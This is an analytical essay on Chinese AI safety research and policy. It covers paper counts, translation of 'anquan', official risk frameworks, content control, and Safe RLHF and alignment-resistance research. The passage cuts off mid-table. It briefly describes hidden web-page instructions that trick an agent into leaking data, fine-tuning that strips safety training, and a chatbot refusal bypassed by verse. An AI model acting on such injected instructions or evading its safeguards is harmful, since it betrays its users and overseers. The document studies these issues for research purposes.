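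China would need another 5,057 articles to match the American total for safety, so ETO would have to have missed about three Chinese papers for every four it found. That seems like a lot for machine learning, since ambitious computer scientists in Beijing want to publish at NeurIPS and write in English anyway. An undercount that large is less implausible under ETO's broad definition of safety, which also covers governance measures that affect how safely a system works.

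Which kinds of papers are missing may matter more than how many. A lawyer in Shanghai who writes about liability for AI accidents probably writes for Chinese readers and advances her career by publishing in Chinese, as does an engineer who explains how a factory should test a robot. The language filter therefore probably removes more work on law, policy and industrial practice than on algorithms. Standards from TC260 influence what Chinese companies test, but they are not scholarly articles, so paper counts would omit them in any language.

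The count also misses articles written only in Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish, as it does those written only in Chinese. Japanese is the second most common language for titles in ETO's database, after English, at 5%.

Some Western work is missing too. Hung attributes part of the decline in the American share of AI papers to researchers moving to technology companies, whose results are less likely to reach the databases. Much of the discussion on LessWrong and the other forums never becomes a paper. These gaps make American and British output look smaller than it is, so the errors in ETO's comparison do not all bias it in the same direction.

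### Concordia AI's count of frontier papers

Concordia AI began its series *State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, where its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the report with other participants. The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), uses much narrower criteria than ETO's. It includes papers and preprints with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" if they study large models or AI models for scientific research. Eligible topics include attacks that make frontier models misbehave and the misuse of these models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The report excludes safety work on smaller models and research on military AI, data security and the protection of model weights from theft.

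Under these rules, Concordia AI found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months. It released the 2026 edition on 14 July 2026, along with an interactive website. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives that edition's main figures as around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

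The monthly figure has almost quadrupled in two years. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure is an average, while the later ones are for single months, and counts can rise before a conference deadline. Safety research has also grown worldwide. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers at three big conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It found 370 safety papers in 2024 and 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. If the whole field nearly tripled, China's share may have risen much less than its count.

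That post finds 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and 2026, whereas ETO's shares imply about 56,000 between 2019 and 2024. The difference arises partly because the post classes fairness, explainability and truthfulness separately from safety, and partly because it leaves out journals, workshops and preprints. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on its list, so most of the growth comes from outside the established safety community. Some of these papers are presumably Chinese, but the post sorts them by organisation, not by country.

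Concordia AI also counts research groups. In 2024 it listed a group if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. This produced 11 groups, down from 13 the year before because the threshold was higher. EconoTimes reports that the 2026 edition lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. The increase from 11 to 28 measures growth only if the threshold stayed the same after 2024.

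In these lists, a company's nationality does not always match where its researchers work. A team at the Chinese company ByteDance was among the 11 groups in 2024, but researchers in the United States had done the relevant work, so the team counts as Western by place of work. Microsoft Research Asia was also on the list, and its researchers in Beijing count as non-Western even though their employer is American.

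### Why the two counts cannot be combined

ETO's figures for China average 94 safety papers a month over the six years, compared with Concordia AI's 15 a month in early 2024. The two organisations use different criteria, so the difference does not mean that either has miscounted. ETO includes Chinese papers on bias in small credit-scoring models, but Concordia AI does not. Both include Peking University preprints on aligning large language models, so adding the totals would count those papers twice.

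Subtracting one count from the other doesn't work either. ETO's classifier misses about a fifth of safety papers, some of which Concordia AI may have found. ETO also counts a paper as Chinese if it has even one author, in any position, at a Chinese institution, while Concordia AI requires a substantial contribution.

The two sources also cover different periods. ETO's total ends in 2024, before most of the growth that Concordia AI reports. Concordia AI's 57 papers can't be converted into a share of world research without a count of American, British and Indian papers under the same rules. Of the two, only ETO's data can be used to compare China with other countries, but they can't be used to isolate Chinese work on frontier models, as Concordia AI's can.

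### Who brings Chinese work to English readers

Most safety researchers in London or San Francisco learn about work in Chinese through a few intermediaries. One of these, Concordia AI, had briefed over a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind, on its first report by spring 2024. In October 2026 a delegation went to OpenAI's headquarters to brief technical staff, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026).

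ChinAI offers translations by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. ChinaTalk is a podcast, a newsletter and a small research organisation. Its founder explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* that he started it while living in China and now runs it from the United States with about five researchers.

These intermediaries have to choose what to cover, and their readers influence the choice. Ding lets subscribers vote on what to translate, and they chose an announcement about model testing, as he reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Voting is a fair way to serve an audience, but people tend to vote for subjects they already recognise, so a Chinese essay on a danger that nobody in California has named is less likely to be chosen.

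The tracking reports sort Chinese papers into Western categories for Western readers. Concordia AI's 2024 edition uses alignment, robustness, monitoring and systemic safety, categories adapted from Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The China AI Bulletin, another English-language newsletter, offers news of Chinese papers on "alignment, robustness, evaluations, and other safety-relevant topics". Chinese work that fits these categories is easy to present as familiar. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Tse, introduces Chinese researchers as people with "the same safety concerns" as its listeners.

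Chinese documents can look incomplete when they do not cover the risks a reader is looking for. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes new national standards on AI security as focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #24* notes that a white paper on arms control discusses AI and chemicals but not other weapons or cyberattacks. Both observations are useful for judging whether China is preparing for catastrophic misuse, but less useful for learning what the officials who wrote the documents were trying to prevent.

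Readers who look only at the reports' charts can miss problems that are framed differently. In 2024 Concordia AI listed under evaluations a benchmark that tests for Chinese values such as harmony. The chart of categories shows it only as one more evaluation paper, but the accompanying text mentions harmony. The categories probably misdescribe few of the papers, because Chinese authors who work on large models often use the English terms themselves.

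Concordia AI's inclusion rules narrow the count further by leaving out most security topics, which *anquan* also covers. The organization also found that the safety projects of several Chinese industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security. The English count could therefore leave out a study of how to keep a chatbot's training data from leaking, even if it is central to AI safety in the Chinese sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western researchers underestimate such differences, above all the priority that Chinese standards give to political security.

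The intermediaries know about this problem. Ding translates *anquan* as "Safety/Security", and Concordia AI does the same where the meaning is ambiguous. ChinaTalk wrote in Manifund's *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI* that the scope of AI safety in China was still forming, and mentioned misinformation and employment as well as the risks of very advanced AI. Chinese-speaking researchers could measure the loss by sorting a sample of articles under headings drawn from the articles themselves and counting how many fit Hendrycks's categories.

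### What a count can show about problem framing

The evidence on participation is fairly strong. China produces the second-most safety papers in English, even allowing for a large margin of error, and its researchers write many of the papers that others cite. India's output is growing fast but has attracted little attention so far.

None of this shows who chose the problems. In ETO's count, a university that introduced a widely used test ranks equal to one that published the same number of papers on methods for passing it. Shares of the most-cited papers help only a little, because a method for passing the test may be cited as often as the test itself.

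ETO's rules make the difficulty worse. Its definition excludes research agendas, and a paper is less likely to qualify if its main contribution is "reframing a problem, defining questions for future research" or something equally abstract. These rules are sensible for finding technical work, but they would probably exclude a new version of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose main contribution was a list of problems. Akter's paper on household leakage might also be excluded, both because it reframes a problem and because most privacy research falls outside the definition. An influential research agenda, whether Chinese or American, could be missing for the same reason. Finding one requires reading the papers and tracing where their definitions and tests came from.

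## What Chinese sources mean by AI safety

Chinese officials set out their views on AI safety mostly in standards, essays and Party journals, which counts of papers don't include. These texts repeatedly use the words *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security"), which can refer to different kinds of danger, and *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), which doesn't specify who should be in control.

### Translating *anquan*

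In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and other unintended harm, while security means protection from people with hostile aims. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. It appears twice on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee translates it as "Safety" in the title but as part of "Cybersecurity" in its own name. English readers therefore see a computer-security body that has taken up a second subject, although Chinese uses the same word for both.

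The choice of translation matters more when a text announces a policy. In July 2024 a plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. "AI safety supervision" suggests inspectors checking products, while "AI security supervision" suggests police and intelligence officers looking for enemies. The context supports both translations. An expert interviewed by China Media Project takes the phrase to mean public safety, not control of content, but the official study materials class it under both national security and public safety, according to Ng. AI Safety in China uses both words, "safety/security oversight", in its account of the article on AI that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025.

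A translation can also drop the word "security". In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published an essay on AI. In Cowhig's translation, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen wants a system for controlling "AI security risks". *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an English report on the essay in the state newspaper China Daily, mentions only "risks related to artificial intelligence", which could also describe the concerns of a consumer regulator.

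### Who is to control what

*Kekong* translates easily as "controllable", but neither word specifies who has control. The examples below come from TC260's framework and from two documents that Concordia AI summarised, a government white paper on arms control and a CAICT report.

| Phrase | Where it occurs | Who is to control what |
|---|---|---|
| "Preventing loss of control" (防范失控) | A principle of TC260's framework | People control AI |
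| "Controllable" sandbox (可控的沙箱) | The framework's advice on regulation | Regulators control trials of AI |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable military applications" | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | People control weapons |
| "Controllable risk" | CAICT's tests of coding models | Unclear; apparently the best grade, above "low risk" |
| "Ensure safety and controllability" (确保安全可控) | A guiding principle of TC260's framework | Left open |

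The last phrase is the vaguest and the most common. In Chinese technology policy, it has also long described equipment that no foreign supplier can tamper with or cut off, so it can refer to control by China rather than control by humans.

Xi Jinping told his American hosts in September 2026 that AI must stay under "human control". In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) responds by asking "whose control?". If an AI agent copies itself to servers abroad and its developer cannot stop it, nobody controls it. If a user downloads an obedient model and has it write 10,000 posts mocking a provincial governor, the user has full control of the model. A safety researcher in London might find nothing wrong with that model, but a Chinese censor would hardly call it controllable.

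A government can also control AI by controlling people. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. Officials who trust these measures have less reason to fear losing control of AI, although the measures would work only where the police can reach the computers. This may help explain why Chinese policymakers, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), largely see AI as powerful but governable.

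### Risk categories in three official documents

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. It worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and brought in research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice. TC260 sorts risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks (内生) come from the AI technology itself.
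- Application risks (应用) come from the way people use it.
- Derivative risks (衍生) are its wider effects on society. One heading in the English text calls them "secondary" risks.

The first version, in 2024, focused on inherent and application risks, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The second, in 2025, added derivative risks such as effects on employment and ethics. Version 3.0 separately lists the risks of AI agents and of embodied AI, such as robots, because, Wen says, what an agent does online can now have effects in the physical world.

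TC260 goes further in the preface than in any of these categories. It states that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models optimise and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will escape human foresight and control. This is close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. But the framework also makes AI innovation the "first priority", and it is not binding. Wen calls it a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on the 2025 version, describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules.

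CAICT, the institute under the industry ministry, addressed priorities more directly in a 58-page report of November 2025. Its four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI. They ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, with the following results, as reported by Concordia AI:

| Priority | Risk | Reasons |
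|---|---|---|
| High | Harms that current systems already cause (no examples) | Serious and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less serious, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Extremely serious, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, among others | Limited threat so far |

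CAICT accepts that loss of control would be extremely serious, and it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It ranks the risk low partly because it judges that loss of control is unlikely soon. The method also contributes, because two of its variables, likelihood and maturity, overlap. Loss of control is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so the ranking partly counts the same reason twice. An American researcher who expected AGI within three years could accept CAICT's three variables and still rank loss of control first.

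The report also covers frontier models. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from three Chinese developers and found that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. According to ChinAI, the report also discusses "value alignment lapses" and draws on work from Germany and the United States. It counts low-quality AI content as "information pollution", citing a Chinese news platform that had blocked over 930,000 such items.

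Chen Yixin's essay appeared in the CAC's journal the day before TC260 released its framework. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) lists six risks from the essay. Chen begins with threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", above all from hostile forces that use AI to fabricate political rumours. The other five are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and military uses. Under cyberattacks, Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but does not allege that anyone had used them against China.

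None of the six headings concerns an AI system that its developers cannot stop. The heading on social governance might include the passive form of loss of control, but Chen worries mainly about what other people will do with AI. All three documents treat AI-assisted cyberattacks as a serious risk. They differ on loss of control, which TC260 treats as a matter of principle and CAICT leaves for later.

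### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with much stronger language. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than a period of rapid progress. In English, an intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

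The essay's official standing is disputed. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, says it contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay does not call for slowing AI development.

Both readings can be right. The Party would be unlikely to let its theory journal discuss human extinction if it considered the subject foolish or disloyal, so the essay makes it easier for other people in China to raise the subject. The 2024 plenum's sentence on supervising AI is vaguer but has far more authority than the essay, because the Central Committee adopted it and Xi helped edit the study materials. A similar sentence about an intelligence explosion in a Party decision or a national plan would be good evidence that the leadership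 shares the essay's view.

### Scholars and company leaders writing in their own names

Some Chinese scholars go further than the government. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that superintelligent systems could threaten human existence and that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have legal power to suspend their development or deployment. According to Concordia AI, Zhou wants strict conditions on this power and acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. The proposal is not state policy, although the academy is a state institution.

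Zhang Yaqin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, put truly autonomous AGI 15 to 20 years away in a lecture published in March 2026, which is compatible with CAICT's low rank for loss of control. But according to AI Safety in China, Zhang also said that the threat of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium. CAICT's report does not discuss such weapons.

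Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows comments by several scientists, including Huang Tiejun, over a number of years. It finds that they worry about both immediate problems and risks that could arise soon, though they are sometimes vague about details. Company leaders seem less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have begun taking AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, that would affect which dangers they prepare for.

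### Control against speed

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that the United States and China are having different debates. Americans weigh safety against speed, asking how fast developers should make models more capable, given how well anyone can test and secure them. In China, according to Lee, the main tension is between speed and the Party's control over information, data and social order. Speed there includes how fast the country adopts AI as well as how fast laboratories improve it. The Chinese government wants the adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

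Lee says that the Ministry of State Security and the CAC favor control, while the industry ministry and the national planning commission favor speed, but concedes that the division is less clear in practice.

Chen's essay begins with political security, which supports the thesis's claim about control. It gives less support to the claim that security and development are in tension. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", and Lee also reads Chen as treating security as the condition that lets development continue. If that reading is right, Chen sees no need to sacrifice one for the other.

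TC260's framework fits Lee's thesis less well. The CAC supervised the framework, but its principle on loss of control and its preface on self-improving models concern the technology itself, which Lee describes as the American focus. CAICT belongs to the ministry that Lee associates with speed, but it measures whether coding models help attackers. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council halt dangerous development plainly sets safety against speed.

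Lee acknowledges Chinese work on frontier risk, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's "red lines" and "yellow lines", but argues that the people who do it have much less power than the security and industry ministries. The documents support this. TC260's warning is not binding, CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks, and the *Qiushi* essay, which appeared seven weeks after Lee's, contains no call to slow down. Lee's thesis therefore explains which institutions have power better than it explains what Chinese writers on AI worry about.

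Lee's comparison is also uneven, because the American side includes the heads of AI companies while the Chinese side is mainly ministries. The difference between the two governments is smaller. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", and neither government agreed to any slowdown when Xi visited Washington in September 2026.

### Content control and frontier risk

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must first file the model with the CAC and meet its standards. One standard, in force since November 2025, requires the company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. According to China Media Project, the standard lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability".

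Developers comply with these rules using the ordinary methods of AI safety: filtering training data, testing the model with adversarial questions and training it to refuse. The same procedure can teach a model to withhold a recipe for nerve gas or to avoid the subject of Taiwan, and both count as alignment if alignment means respecting the limits that developers intend.

Reviews of political content and tests for dangerous behaviour have different criteria for success. China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and gave a standard text about the government's efforts, while Alibaba's named some and also praised the government's work. An examiner of political content might pass the first two answers, but they don't show whether a model would deceive its operator or help someone break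 into a power station.

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, treats "content safety" and "frontier safety", which includes deception and loss of control, as separate dimensions. AI Safety in China notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of the new risks. CAICT's 2025 report compared foreign and Chinese benchmarks and found that foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese ones emphasise compliance with China's laws, policies and values.

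Content control shares methods, staff and regulators with research on frontier risk, but it belongs to AI safety research only where the content could lead to serious harm. A Chinese laboratory may use *anquan* both for testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide and for testing whether it repeats the official position on Taiwan, but only the first is AI safety research.

### A wider concept of safety or protection of the regime

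A broad concept of AI safety has practical advantages, especially for AI agents. In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that trick it into leaking data. Such an incident is both an attack and a malfunction, because the agent does something its user never wanted. Researchers who separate safety from security may each study only half of the problem. TC260 later mapped 11 threats from agents, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the recommended measures include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control.

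The broad concept of safety also covers people whom a narrow focus on catastrophe leaves out, such as children. Since July 2026, Chinese rules on AI companions have banned virtual partners for minors and required parental consent for users under 14, restrictions that parents would recognize as safety measures even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

The OpenClaw episode also shows the drawback. The Ministry of State Security issued its own guide to the agent and warned that it could spread misinformation. The ministry's head counts "political rumors" among the dangers of AI, so this warning may cover criticism of the government as well as fraud. China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the CAC's standard helped to write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research and public art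 as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism", so a safety test of this kind protects officials from the public.

The Party's interest in staying in power can still favour work on frontier risk, because a system that nobody can control would also be outside the Party's control. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Hengesbaugh asks what would happen to Chinese developers whose agent escaped its test environment and hacked a government agency. They would probably fare badly under existing law, so they have a reason to be cautious.

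Public safety and government security are different interests when the state is the source of the harm. China Media Project cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who considers AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information a catastrophic risk. An official who equates the two interests has no way to classify such a risk, but some Chinese scholars recognize that the state can misuse AI. Zhou wants an AI law to stop both public and private bodies from using AI to extend their power improperly. A draft law from Nanjing University would restrict the state's use of AI and ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance", though it would still permit any surveillance that the law allows.

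## Research problems put forward by Chinese groups

Chinese researchers have proposed their own accounts of what alignment consists of, why it wears off and when a model becomes too dangerous to release. The five contributions below come from Peking University, Zeng Yi's group in Beijing and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each reformulates a problem that people in the United States or Britain had already stated. Safe RLHF, a training method from Peking University, has had the clearest influence abroad, where researchers were still revising its formulation in 2026.

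### Peking University's map of alignment

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, wrote a long introduction to the field for beginners. Sixteen of the 24 authors worked at Peking University, among them the government adviser Gao Wen. Four worked in Britain or the United States, and Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also took part. They sum up the aims of alignment in the acronym RICE:

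- *Robustness* means that a system works reliably in unfamiliar situations and under attack.
- *Interpretability* means that people can understand its reasoning and that it does not hide it.
- *Controllability* means that people can direct it and step in when necessary.
- *Ethicality* means that it respects society's norms and values.

Ji and colleagues define controllability more specifically than official Chinese documents, which often leave open who is to control what. Their definition covers human oversight during training and requires that a system not resist when people shut it down or change its goals. They define ethicality more vaguely, partly by "global moral standards", and concede that universally consistent human values may not exist.

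*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* divides the work of alignment into two parts. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements. It includes learning from human feedback and keeping the system aligned in situations its training data did not cover. Backward alignment checks the trained system and revises the requirements, through assurance (such as safety tests) and governance by companies, governments and outside auditors. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse requests for poison recipes, and testers find that it complies when the request is in verse. The company then revises the requirements to cover such requests and trains the chatbot again.

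Most of the problems in the survey were already known. Reward hacking, distributional shift and scalable oversight all appear in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The survey arranged them in a new way. Many researchers at the time distinguished outer alignment (whether the objective that designers give a system matches what they want) from inner alignment (whether the system's behaviour reflects that objective). Ji and colleagues report complaints that people use these terms in different ways. Their two kinds of training problem correspond roughly to outer and inner alignment. They also count assurance and governance as part of alignment, which have no counterpart in the older scheme, so auditors and regulators do alignment work by their definition.

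Some researchers abroad adopted the four aims. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), from a group in Paris, uses them to explain what a system would gain from understanding the effects of its actions. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), an Australian survey, presents them alongside an earlier classification that treats robustness and monitoring as separate from alignment. Neither paper is evidence that anyone trains or tests systems differently because of the Chinese survey. It changed how some readers see the field, but researchers would have been working on the problems it lists anyway.

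### Safe RLHF: separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. Because each answer gets a single score, the people comparing answers have to weigh usefulness against danger. Researchers at Anthropic described this conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores the two separately.

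Labellers first check every answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The group had already used this labelling method in *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes its dataset. The group trains two models on the rankings. The reward model *R* scores helpfulness, and the cost model *C* gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

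Ideally, the chatbot would earn as much reward as possible while keeping *C* at or below zero for every answer. Dai and colleagues credit this objective to a 2017 paper by Chow and others on reinforcement learning with limits on risk. Since they could not guarantee safety for every possible answer, they limited the average cost instead:

maximise E[*R*(*y*, *x*)] subject to E[*C*(*y*, *x*)] + *d* ≤ 0

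Here *x* is the user's prompt, *y* is the answer, E is the average over prompts and answers, and *d* is a number that developers raise to make the limit stricter. Training turns the limit into a penalty:

minimise over *θ*, and maximise over *λ* ≥ 0, the quantity −E[*R*] + *λ*(E[*C*] + *d*)

Here *θ* denotes the chatbot's parameters, and *λ* sets how heavily harm is penalized. *λ* rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below the limit.

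Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car. The table gives three possible answers with invented rewards and costs. The last three columns show the score *R* − *λC* when developers fix *λ* in advance.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at *λ* = 0.2 | Score at *λ* = 0.8 | Score at *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 5 | 3 | **4.4** | 2.6 | −1 |
| Advice to call a locksmith | 3 | −1 | 3.2 | **3.8** | 5 |
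| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | **8** |

Safe RLHF addresses the problem of how heavily to penalize harmful answers when training a chatbot. If the penalty has a weight of 0.2, the chatbot teaches anyone who asks how to break into cars. At a weight of 2, it refuses to answer, although advice to call a locksmith would help an honest driver and harm nobody. It gives that advice only when the weight is between 0.5 and 1. Developers who fix the weight in advance have to guess it, whereas Safe RLHF finds it during training.

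However, a limit on the average cost still allows some high-cost answers. With *d* = 0, the chatbot does best by giving full instructions a quarter of the time and recommending a locksmith otherwise. Its average cost is then 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, which meets the limit, and its average reward is 3.5 instead of 3. Setting *d* = 1 removes this incentive, because the average cost must then be −1 or lower.

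Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. On their test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final version more helpful than the original. None of the seven fixed penalties for harm that the group tried, from 0.01 to 100, did as well on both measures. Labellers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). Some test questions came from the same rounds of attacks that supplied the training questions, so the method may do less well against unfamiliar attacks. The tests also covered only single questions, not conversations.

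Researchers outside China have built on this formulation since 2024. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), from Tulane University, keeps the cost model and the limit but replaces reinforcement learning with a simpler training method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates the problem and uses a fixed penalty instead of one that changes during training. The Peking University group extended the method to models that handle images in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025).

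*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes further successors. One, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, adds a high-confidence statistical guarantee. Another constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the weakness in the locked-car example. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

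After Safe RLHF, some researchers changed what they optimise, which is good evidence of uptake. The paper therefore reframed a known problem, but it probably did not set the agenda. Three months before the paper appeared, Meta had released Llama 2, which was trained using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted by hand. Another group would probably have tried a constrained version soon afterwards.

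### Why safety training wears off

A small amount of further training (fine-tuning) can remove a model's safeguards, even if the new data are harmless. Researchers in the United States and elsewhere had reported this by 2023, but the cause was unclear. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues, also at Peking University, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that after a disturbance they tend to return to what they learned in pre-training, the initial training on enormous quantities of text.

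The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size saves the most bits by fitting its largest dataset closely. When new training disturbs it, it gives up its fit to the small alignment dataset first. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs in a row, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

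*F* ∝ |*Dᵢ*| × Δ*KLᵢ*

Here |*Dᵢ*| is the size of dataset *i*, and Δ*KLᵢ* is the change in the distance between the model's output and that dataset. Their product is roughly the same for every dataset. If a model were trained on 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the disturbance would move it about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pre-training data.

To test for *resistance*, Ji and colleagues divided a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after each part. They trained each copy on answers written by another. Training an early copy on a later copy's answers continues the alignment, while training a later copy on an early copy's answers reverses it. If models resist alignment, the reverse direction should be easier and give a lower training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning.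 The table shows the losses from training the first and third copies on each other's answers, with the reverse direction first.

| Training data | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| Truthful answers | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| Safe answers | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

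The reverse direction had the lower loss in all 27 of the group's comparisons, including these nine, but some differences were very small. For Llama2-7B, the loss was 29% lower on general instructions but only 1% lower on safe answers, which matter most for safety. The two directions also use different texts as targets. If early copies write more predictable answers, any model would learn those answers with a lower loss, whether or not it resists alignment.

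Ji and colleagues also tested for *rebound*. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the results with the cost model from Safe RLHF. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the early drop. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pre-training.

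The experiments cannot show whether this also holds for frontier models, because the largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters. If it does, adding more safety examples will not protect a model that anyone can download and retrain, and the problem will get worse as models grow. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem assumes a particular distribution of data and that they could not afford to test the hypothesis throughout pre-training and alignment.

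Researchers already knew that safety training was fragile. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, by the Peking University group, proposed a law that might explain why. In the same month, an American-led group proposed a rival explanation, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave the Peking University paper one of its best-paper awards in 2025, so reviewers abroad valued it. Uptake would require more than an award, such as a developer using the ratio of the two datasets' sizes to predict how quickly retraining will remove its safeguards.

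### From superalignment to co-alignment

In 2023 OpenAI defined superalignment as the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intent. It experimented with letting a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues start from OpenAI's definition in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), but reject the idea that only the AI should adapt. They expect that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep values people had imposed on it. They argue that humans and AI should instead develop shared values together, so human values must change too.

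The proposal makes demands on AI systems, on the people who oversee them and on society:

| Area | What co-alignment would require |
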